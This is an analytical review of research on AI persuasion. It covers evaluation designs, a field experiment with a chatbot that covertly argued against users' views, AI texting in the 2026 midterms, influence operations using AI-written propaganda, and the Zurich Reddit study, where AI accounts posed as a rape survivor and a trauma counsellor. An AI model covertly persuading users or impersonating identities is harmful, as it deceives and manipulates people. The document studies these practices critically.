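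### Are these faults peculiar to machine learning?

The criticisms are fair, but most of them also apply to research outside AI companies. For example, in the academic study *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2024) asked human judges how persuasive machine-written arguments were, much as OpenAI did with Reddit replies.

| Weakness | Example from automated tests or AI companies | Similar weakness elsewhere |
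|---|---|---|
| No human outcome | MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | Social science that uses language models as survey respondents |
| Simulated people not checked against human behaviour | GPT-4o as the target in MakeMePay | Simulated survey samples checked only against stated opinions |
| Ratings of persuasiveness instead of attitude change | OpenAI's ChangeMyView test | Breum and colleagues |
| Few issues | The test on eating less meat | Argyle and colleagues' experiments, with one issue each |
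| No follow-up | Anthropic | Nearly all persuasion experiments up to 2024 |
| Weak human comparators | Anthropic's untrained writers | The quiz experiment, whose persuaders wrote about 14 words per question |
| No neutral control on the same issue | Anthropic | Lin and colleagues' candidate experiments |

The examples in a row aren't always equally serious. Lin and colleagues could still estimate the gap between opposing AIs, while a test that doesn't measure any human outcome can't estimate how much it persuades people. AI companies also did better on some points. Anthropic's study covered 28 topics, compared with two in Argyle and colleagues' study, and DeepMind measured petition signatures and donations. Psychologists often don't measure behaviour either. Kutzner and colleagues cite counts in which only 6% to 18% of studies did.

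Many teams are also too mixed to assign to one discipline. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who ran the conspiracy experiments, worked with AI safety researchers on the study by Kowal and colleagues. The meat test, which used simulated persuadees, first appeared at a workshop on combining language technology with psychology.

A test's design probably depends more on its purpose than on the training of the people who ran it. A developer checking dozens of versions before a deadline needs scores quickly, so it uses a model to simulate the person being persuaded. An academic team studying one model has months to recruit people, but may have the budget to test only one or two issues. Either design can be reasonable for its purpose, but problems arise when a developer uses a score from a game between two models to decide how much risk its model poses to people.

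## From paid participants to ordinary use

Persuasion experiments with real people avoid many of the faults of games between models, but most of them skip the difficult step of getting someone's attention. Participants have usually agreed to talk to a chatbot for a fee, while a voter who gets a text from a campaign can delete it. This difference limits the experiments' external validity, or how far their results hold outside the study.

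### Reach, engagement and effect

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992: people must receive a message before they can accept it. With a chatbot it helps to split the first step again, because someone can see an invitation to chat and ignore it:

population impact = share reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage

Suppose a council invites 40% of residents to chat about a congestion charge, 5% of those invited accept, and the chat raises their support by 7 scale points. Average support across the city rises by 0.4 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.14 points. In an experiment that pays everyone to chat, the invitation and acceptance rates are both 100%, so the measured effect is 7 points. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the city-wide effect to 0.28 points, while getting half of the invited residents to take part would raise it to 1.4.

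The last term has to describe the people who would actually engage. Those who accept the council's invitation may already strongly support the charge, or may want to argue, so a figure from a paid sample could be too high or too low for them. The formula also leaves out anyone who hears the arguments from a friend.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared forced and ordinary exposure in one preregistered field experiment. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

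Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Assuming the 28-point standard deviation from the congestion-charge example, 0.36 standard deviations is about 10 scale points, close to the 9.4-point average in the Levers experiments. So when a chatbot openly argued with these participants, they seem to have been about as persuadable as those in earlier studies.

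Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. The strength of that conclusion depends partly on how often the policy came up. If it came up for everybody, covert argument barely works. But if it came up for only one person in ten, and persuaded that person as well as an overt conversation would have, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what he found. In that case the effect was small because most people had other things to talk about, not because they resisted the arguments, and it might be much larger for a topic that people often ask about.

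Timing may also explain some of the gap. The overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use, while some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old by the end. In the Levers experiments, more than half of the effect had disappeared after a month.

The estimate for covert persuasion is also less precise than the title suggests. If the three groups were equal in size, everyone answered the final survey, and earlier ratings correlated with later ones at 0.8, the standard error would be a little under 0.03 standard deviations. The interval would then run from about −0.02 to 0.09. Even the upper end is a quarter of the effect of the overt conversation, so the finding that overt conversation had a larger effect would hold, but the data would not rule out a covert effect of 2 or 3 scale points.

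People may trust the custom-built chatbot less than an assistant they have used for years, or ask it different things. The experiment also covered only one economic policy, so it offers little reassurance about persuasion on vaccines or on a little-known candidate.

The experiment reproduced the usual large effect in its overt conversation, so it doesn't contradict what survey experiments measure. But it shows that researchers can't generalize that effect to people who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Models explicitly instructed to argue for a side persuaded people, while ordinary informative conversation had no detectable effect, and the interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

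Even so, if the 1 percentage point is real, it amounts to 10,000 people per million users. That is about eight times Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact late in a general election, although a policy opinion is probably easier to change than a vote.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign can buy attention, so the share of people who engage depends on how much it spends. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) combined a message's persuasive effect with the cost of exposing people to it. They ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In one, a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for undocumented immigrants and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points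 higher five weeks later. In the other, short campaign adverts on three issues were at least as persuasive as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

They then estimated what it would cost to achieve the 5-point lasting effect outside a survey. For video they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would survive when people see the video as a YouTube advert that they can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, partly because real campaigns so often have minimal effects. At $50 per thousand viewings, the cost per persuaded voter is

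($50 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

For chatbots they tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

These figures assume that the chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect, whereas the researchers cut the video's effect by 99%. This difference determines which one is cheaper in the headline comparison, $48 to $74 for the chatbot against $100 for the video. If the video keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect, it is cheaper than all three chatbot options, and at the median expert's estimate of 14% it costs about $7 per persuaded voter.

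Some difference in the discount is reasonable, because a person who types a reply is paying attention and a person waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But 100% is generous, because the first two costs count anyone on Meta who typed at least one statement, while the median participant in the survey experiments took four turns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect, since people on Prolific seemed more willing to engage than people on Meta.

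The term "persuaded voter" is also loose. The 5 points are a change in support for a tuition policy, and the calculation counts each changed opinion as a vote. Few people choose a candidate on that issue alone, so winning a vote could cost far more than estimated with either method.

The same work gives a rare measurement of engagement. The Meta advert that offered $1 reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person made at least two statements, or 0.9% of those reached. Shown to 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and change 57,000 opinions. A month-long YouTube campaign with 42 million viewers would change an estimated 21,000. That is roughly 440 changed opinions per million people reached by the chatbot advert and 500 per million reached by the video, even though only the chatbot needs people to reply. The similarity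 between these rates also depends on the 1% assumption.

Models have since improved, and Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer ones outperform campaign adverts once people are in the conversation. Doubling a chatbot's lasting effect would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not reach the 99% of people who ignored the advert.

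### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns tried this on a large scale before the November 2026 midterm elections. A Republican strategist quoted in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) says that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The campaign gives the model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The model records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that even Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used AI texting.

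One firm, Vector Political, told CBS News that over 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per hundred texts. If each conversation raised support for a candidate by an average of 5 scale points, the average effect per text would be 0.012 × 5 = 0.06 points. If the conversations instead raised the share of people choosing the candidate by 5 percentage points, they would have gained the candidate about 1,750 supporters, or one for about every 1,700 texts.

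The result depends on what counts as a conversation. A partner at the firm told KERA News in July that about 5–10% of people respond to texts, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more. At 5–10%, 3 million texts would have brought 150,000 to 300,000 replies, so the count of 35,000 conversations must leave out most replies, perhaps because they were a single word such as "stop". Some voters also received several texts, so the share of people who had a conversation would be higher than the share of texts that led to one. But the median conversation in the experiments by Chen and colleagues was about ten texts long. If only 10–20% of the 35,000 conversations reached that length, and shorter ones had no effect, the gain falls from 1,750 supporters to between 175 and 350.

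People who answer a campaign's text are not a random sample either. Many may already be supporters, whom the conversation can mobilize but rarely needs to persuade. Others may resent being contacted. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about an issue, and reports a penalty both for persuasion and for using AI. One of its descriptions said openly that the chatbot would use persuasion techniques to change the person's opinion, which no campaign would put in a text, so real reactions may be milder.

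None of these counts measures persuasion, because nobody has compared the voters with a control group. If researchers randomized whom to text, they would need more than 10 million voters in each group to detect an effect of 0.06 percentage points with 80% power. It would be far better to wait until someone replies and then randomly assign that person to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, much as Working America's canvassers used a placebo script for voters who had opened the door. With the firm's 35,000 conversations split in half, researchers could detect an effect of 1.5 percentage points if everyone answered a follow-up survey, and just under 5 points if only one in ten did.

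### No sign of an effect, or no way to see one

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks these obstacles will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing their existing views is harder still. The texting figures support his point about attention, but the experiments give less support to his point about existing views. People who initially disagreed often shifted their views a good deal, though Americans' views of Harris and Trump barely changed.

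In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. He calls what happens in studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very firmly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. As evidence, he points to the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that covert foreign campaigns using AI have found few real readers.

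Most of this is weak evidence about chatbots. The $187 million paid for adverts, not conversations with chatbots. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026), many of the adverts altered real footage or showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative. An effect of a few hundredths of a point would also be too small to detect in an election result, and a four-point polling error could easily hide an effect ten times that size.

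Still, the absence counts against the more dramatic predictions. If chatbots were winning over several percent of an electorate, someone would probably have noticed a pattern across races. But the midterms can't distinguish no effect from a small one, so Tadepalli's "no" is too confident.

### When the user starts the conversation

The counterargument is that people increasingly go to chatbots for political information on their own, so no one needs to buy their attention. The researchers who compared AI with debaters and canvassers take this view. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes them as writing that, with growing access, the question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use AI's persuasive ability. David Rand, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, accepts both arguments. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in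 either direction* (2026) reports that he describes engagement as a high bar but expects chatbots to become more important in campaigns.

Estimates of current exposure vary widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a CITP Blog post by Princeton researchers, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. About 65% say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, which reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot.

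The table applies the exposure formula to four cases. The texts and adverts are assumed to reach half of adults and to shift 5% of those who engage. The last two rows are for a hypothetical case in which every chatbot people used for election information covertly argued for the same policy, with the 1-point effect from the eight-week experiment. That effect is already an average over everyone who had the chatbot, whether or not the topic came up.

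| Case | Share reached | Share who engage | Effect, percentage points | Population impact, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI campaign texts | 50% | 1.2% | 5 | 0.03 |
| Meta advert with $1 payment | 50% | 0.9% | 5 | 0.02 |
| Covert chatbots, low estimate of use | 8% | Included in the effect | 1 | 0.08 |
| Covert chatbots, high estimate of use | 40% | Included in the effect | 1 | 0.4 |

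The method with the smallest effect per person has the largest effect on the population because it reaches the most people. The covert rows are hypothetical. They assume that several competing companies promote the same position without anyone noticing, and the 1-point effect may be zero. But they show why a small effect in ordinary use is worth estimating more precisely, and why the owner of a popular chatbot could influence far more people than a campaign with a list of phone numbers.

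Chatbots' current answers about elections show little sign of such pushing. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states let the Princeton researchers ask election questions through the users' accounts. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could use its memory of the user, its answers leaned slightly more towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on ratings by two AI judges. Such answers might reinforce existing views but are unlikely to convert many opponents.

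That behaviour can change quickly. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a repeat of the audit about a week after the vote, with the questions partly in the past tense. ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%. Before the election, 78% of its answers on voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, and afterwards none did. An eight-week experiment with one fixed chatbot can't capture changes like that, so researchers who want to know how much chatbots influence their users would need to keep auditing the products people use.

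## What research on influence operations adds

Researchers studying influence operations usually start with a few suspicious accounts or an odd news site, often long after the campaign began, whereas researchers who audit ChatGPT know which product they are studying. Investigators have to establish who ran the campaign, how far it spread and whether it changed anyone's mind. Researchers running a survey experiment only have to answer the last question, because they chose the message and showed it to everyone in the treatment group.

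### Output, reach, engagement and effect

A campaign's output is the material it publishes. Its reach is the number of people who could have seen that material, and its engagement is their visible responses, such as likes, shares and replies. Its effect is the difference between what people believe or do after the campaign and what they would have believed or done without it.

Investigators can count the first three from platform data, but none of them establishes an effect. A campaign can publish thousands of posts that nobody reads. People who see a post may scroll past it or already agree with it. Replies may come from other fake accounts or from people mocking the post, and someone can change their mind without clicking on anything. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes Pentagon campaigns that bought adverts and reached millions of people. The reactions included Community Notes,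 the corrections that users of X attach to posts.

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake American accounts, published material that up to 126 million Facebook users could have seen between January 2015 and August 2017. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, points out that this well-known figure ignores other platforms and how often each person may have seen the material. Someone who scrolled past one post counts the same as someone who read hundreds.

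### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, then head of investigations at the network analysis firm Graphika, proposed comparing campaigns by how far their messages travel. A breakout happens when people outside the campaign carry its message to a new community. The scale has six categories:

| Category | How far the message has spread | Case |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign against protesters produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died out within hours |
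| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | Spamouflage, a pro-China network, had hundreds of accounts on three platforms but got reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before mainstream media covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake website run by an Iranian operation |
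| Five | Celebrities or politicians | Donald Trump repeated a claim, promoted by the Russian outlet Sputnik, that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian military intelligence stole Democratic Party emails, and senior officials resigned after their release |

A category describes a campaign at one moment. The Internet Research Agency, for example, reached Category Six in 2016 but was back in Category Two by October 2019. Investigators can classify a campaign while it is still running, without knowing what its organizers want.

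The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, which Nimmo considers impractical during a live campaign. A high category therefore indicates potential impact. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organized two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people at one of them to bring guns. This puts the operation in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo defends the rating because an investigator who had found the plan in advance would have needed to act urgently.

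A low category can also be misleading. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but has proved limited for others. A chatbot that persuaded thousands of people in private conversations might stay in Category One.

### Russian accounts and American voters

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, by Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), is the most detailed attempt to measure an effect on voters. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked how they had voted. They also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified which came from Russian accounts.

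An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post on Twitter, but 1% of the study's sample, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average person's timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median person's timeline contained none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly went to people who probably supported Trump already.

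The estimated effect of these posts on voting for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. The comparison needs two adjustments. A vote switched from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a 0.78-point gain from such switches would change it by about 1.6 points. But the estimate covers only Twitter users, who were about 21% of adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the overall margin would change by about 0.3 points.

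The researchers found no significant effect on attitudes after correcting for multiple comparisons. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations (5.6 points on the scale used earlier), so a moderate effect is still possible.

The main weakness is that exposure was not random. It depended on whom people followed and whom Russian operators targeted. Comparing each person's views before and after removes fixed differences between people, but Republicans may have warmed to Trump once he was the nominee, regardless of what they saw on Twitter. Those who already preferred him couldn't switch to him, which could hide an effect. The researchers also knew only which posts were available in a timeline, not which ones people read.

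In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who often used Twitter. They surveyed this group in October and again in November 2017, then compared people who had never interacted with a Russian account to those who first did so between the surveys. They found no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including feelings towards the other party, views on issues and the political accounts people followed.

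However, only 44 people had interacted with a Russian account for the first time, compared with 1,106 who had not. Under the earlier sample-size assumptions, a comparison of that size has 80% power only for effects of about 7 scale points or more, so it could have missed an effect as large as that of many chatbot conversations. A longer analysis included 213 people who had interacted with Russian accounts and again found no significant effect, but its only outcome was a 5-point ideology scale.

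People who mostly followed accounts on their own political side were the most likely to interact with Russian accounts, and these interactions made up just 0.1% of people's likes, mentions and retweets. Bail and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the Russian accounts mostly reached people who were already polarized. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* points out that this selection makes their estimate hard to interpret causally. It also cites a working paper which found that people tweeted differently after contact with Russian bots, though this too was only a correlation. Russian holidays offer a possible way around the problem, because they reduced trolling for reasons unrelated to what American users thought.

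Neither Twitter study covers the stolen emails or Facebook. Eady and colleagues add that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which could have reduced trust in elections even among people who never saw a Russian post.

### Propaganda written by AI

Experiments let researchers show every participant the same kind of material. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns probably linked to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans rated their agreement with the articles' main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

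| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with better-written examples and instructions | 46.4% |
| The same, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

The last figure is probably too high. The researchers picked the best article using the same answers they then averaged, so they partly selected articles that had done well by luck. A propagandist would also have to test the articles on readers to know which to choose.

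The effect of about 20 percentage points is compatible with the near-zero estimate for Russian tweets because the studies differed in both exposure and outcome. Everyone in the treatment group received a full article, often on a topic they knew little about, and then immediately rated its main claim. Most of the Twitter users had few or no Russian posts to read, and the outcome measured was their vote.

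Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real campaign that started using AI. DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site posing as an American news outlet, mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when it began rewriting them with AI. The researchers could date the change because some articles contained parts of the model's instructions. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

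Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the more active part of the earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. But the site also changed its sources at about the same time, and its operators may have made other changes that outsiders couldn't see. Without a similar site that didn't use AI for comparison, the before-and-after figures can't show how much of the growth AI caused.

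Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets persuaded people, with no significant difference in persuasiveness or in how credible people found the site. With about 440 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.19 standard deviations or more, so AI may still have made the articles slightly more or less persuasive.

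Much of the AI's work was also not directly persuasive. The rewritten news probably served to make the site look genuine, so that its invented stories would be easier to believe. One invented story, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress. An experiment that tests one AI-written article at a time would miss this use of AI.

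### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million on close to 300 AI adverts before the November 2026 midterms, mostly in the last months. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least $19.7 million of this spending by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026) and just under $80 million by its September count (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The project relies partly on news reports and disclaimers, so it misses some adverts, and growing press attention could account for part of the increase.

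These figures measure output rather than effect. CNA reports that AI adverts depicted one Democratic candidate laughing at cards celebrating the September 11 attacks and another defacing a Bible. Both candidates won, but they might have won by more without the adverts.

Foreign campaigns produced a lot of material but reached small audiences. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X, with over 1,000 bots to boost them. Graphika found that three China-linked groups drew attention mostly from their own circles. In the Associated Press article *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), the researcher Darren Linvill says there is "no chance" that Spamouflage sways any real political conversation, because it is so bad at imitating Americans.

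According to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), the monitoring company Cyabra estimated that about one in nine posts about six election races looked inauthentic, but that real users' posts got 99.8% of the views on X. If the same share of posts on X was inauthentic, those posts averaged about a sixtieth as many views as genuine ones. Cyabra didn't establish who ran the accounts, and its classification may contain errors.

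A few successes can matter more than thousands of failures. Graphika reported in 2024 that Spamouflage had gained little traction, except for one TikTok video with 1.5 million views. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) reported that an Instagram account featuring an AI-generated female soldier, pictured with Trump, gained nearly a million followers in 2026 before it was suspended. These figures measure reach, so they don't show that the video or the account changed anyone's mind.

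The election passed without major disruption, but this is weak evidence about AI's influence either way. The results could hide a small effect. VOA's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran* also reports that X suspended more than 13,000 accounts in suspected foreign operations, though X published no evidence for its findings. If those suspensions stopped a serious campaign, the election was quiet because of good enforcement rather than weak persuasion. Investigators may also find clumsy operations more easily than skilful ones.

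Some campaigns also have aims that election results don't measure. Linvill says Spamouflage has been more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora into silence than at persuading Americans. The foreign campaigns that investigators found probably changed few votes, because hardly anyone saw them. But that is little evidence of how persuasive the same material would be with a larger audience.

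### Making experiments more realistic

Investigators' findings can help experimenters choose messages that real campaigns use, as Goldstein and colleagues did with actual propaganda. An experiment based on DC Weekly could go further and test whether background news makes an invented story more believable. Researchers could let one group browse a site full of ordinary news and another see only a few articles, then show both the same harmless invented story.

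The source of a message also matters. By election day in 2016, 75% to 80% of exposures to foreign influence accounts came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people followed. Researchers could randomly vary whether participants see a message from an unknown site or from someone they already follow, because a survey that shows an article with no source tests neither situation well.

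Experimenters should also match their participants to a campaign's likely audience. Suppose a post doesn't move strong supporters but moves everyone else by 4 scale points. The average effect would be 2.8 points in a survey sample where 30% are strong supporters, but 0.4 points among the people who see the post if 90% of them are.

To test realistic exposure, researchers could show one group a feed in which about 4 in every 145 political posts come from the campaign, the average proportion in the Twitter study. A second group could see no campaign posts, and a third could see over 100 a day, as the most exposed people did. Testing only the average would miss any effect of heavy exposure.

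These doses come from Twitter in 2016 and may not apply to AI accounts that hold private conversations. Investigators would have few public posts to trace, so they would need platforms or AI companies to tell them how many people replied and how long the conversations lasted. Experimenters could then test conversations of that length.

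## Consent, deception and ethics review

An experiment that closely copies a covert persuasion campaign has to deceive its participants. If participants know beforehand that a chatbot will try to change their minds, the study is easier to justify but reveals less about campaigns that hide their purpose. University ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, decide how much researchers may hide and what they owe participants in return.

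### What a committee asks

Committees normally expect informed consent, which means that people decide whether to take part after researchers explain what the study involves, what could go wrong and that they can stop at any time. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst describes when a committee might waive this requirement. The risks should be no greater than those of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the answer should be valuable enough to justify the waiver. Researchers must debrief participants as soon as possible afterwards by telling them what happened and why, and must let them withdraw their data.

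Most persuasion experiments involve milder deception. Participants know they are in a study but not exactly what it tests. For example, researchers may describe a fake-news experiment as a study of news consumption, according to psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, cited in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The chatbots in the petition study similarly concealed that their goal was to get a signature.

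The risk depends on the topic and the person. A bad argument about a congestion charge does little harm, but a false claim about a medicine could lead someone to stop taking it. Google DeepMind avoided that danger by using invented supplements, which nobody could buy afterwards. Committees also ask whether a study might include children, people in a mental health crisis or others whom a persuasive chatbot could easily harm. Survey companies can limit recruitment to adults, but researchers on a pseudonymous forum often can't tell who is replying.

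Transcripts create a privacy risk even without names. A participant might tell a chatbot that they are a paramedic in a town of 3,000 adults and that their daughter has epilepsy. If one adult in 1,000 is a paramedic, the first detail leaves about three people, and the second probably identifies one of them. Researchers can remove such details or share transcripts only with approved colleagues, but either step makes it harder for others to check their work. The company that runs the model may also receive the conversations, so researchers should disclose this in the consent form. European data protection law gives political opinions extra protection, and a chat about politics is likely to reveal them.

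### Research that could change an election

A political experiment can affect people who did not take part. In October 2014, political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth sent about 100,000 Montana voters a "Voter Information Guide" bearing the state seal. The guide placed candidates for the state's nonpartisan supreme court on a left–right scale beside Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. The researchers were testing whether this information would encourage people to vote in judicial elections.

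Many voters mistook the mailer for an official document, and the presidents of Dartmouth and Stanford apologized. Dartmouth's review board had approved the project, but the researchers had not submitted it to Stanford's. In 2015, Montana's commissioner of political practices found that the project had broken state campaign law.

If one recipient in 100 had switched candidates, the margin would have changed by about 2,000 votes. A standard review of risks to participants could easily miss this, because the risk is not in reading the leaflet but in changing who is elected judge, which affects everyone in the state.

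Under the American Political Science Association's 2020 principles, researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of political processes without the consent of the people they directly engage. They should usually seek consent, especially if people would plausibly refuse it, and cannot leave ethical judgement to review boards.

Researchers can limit their influence on an election by keeping samples small and arguing for both sides. Lin and colleagues did both in their candidate experiments, so their effects on the result should have largely cancelled out. The Montana mailer told voters that a judicial candidate resembled Obama, which could clearly help one side more than the other even though the mailer did not endorse anyone.

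### The Zurich experiment

The best-known ethics dispute in AI persuasion research concerns an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum of almost 4 million users from which OpenAI also took posts for its own test. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used covert AI accounts to argue with people there. They wrote in their anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that they wanted to measure persuasion outside artificial settings, where paid participants know they are being observed.

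The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers trained a model on comments that had changed people's views. The system wrote 16 drafts, a model chose the best, and an account published it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

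Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful, so they had apparently approved these identities.

The university's arts and social sciences ethics committee assessed the plan in April 2024 as one of four proposed studies. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The researchers went against the last recommendation by posting undisclosed AI comments, which the forum banned, and they told neither the moderators nor the users beforehand.

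The university ethics committee's advice wasn't legally binding. Swiss law requires independent approval for research on disease and the human body, but not for a study of political arguments. In their summary, the researchers nonetheless say that the committee approved the experiment.

The committee also seems to have reviewed a different design from the one the researchers used. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, report that it had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers later added personalized replies without asking for new approval. The preregistration, which doesn't need anyone's approval, did include the instructions for profiling users, so the change was mainly from the design the committee had reviewed.

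The researchers' later account also differed from the registered plan. They said personalization relied only on broad demographic attributes, but the plan called for the AI to use personal information to write more persuasive arguments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The profiling model's instructions also included the false statement that users had given informed consent.

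### Disclosure and reaction

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and filed a complaint asking the university to stop publication. They had helped researchers before, but objected that this team had not asked them first and had done more than observe users (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

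Reddit suspended the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university formally warned the principal investigator but initially called the risks minimal and said that blocking publication would be disproportionate. It later said that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. Its committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities.

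The researchers at first defended breaking the forum's rules by citing the topic's importance to society. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and decided not to publish the results.

Hurst says she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing with a chance to withdraw. She thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen the impersonation. Committees are likely to face this problem whenever a model writes the messages, because they can approve its instructions without knowing what it will write. They could ask for a large set of trial transcripts beforehand and require researchers to pause the study if new kinds of claims appear.

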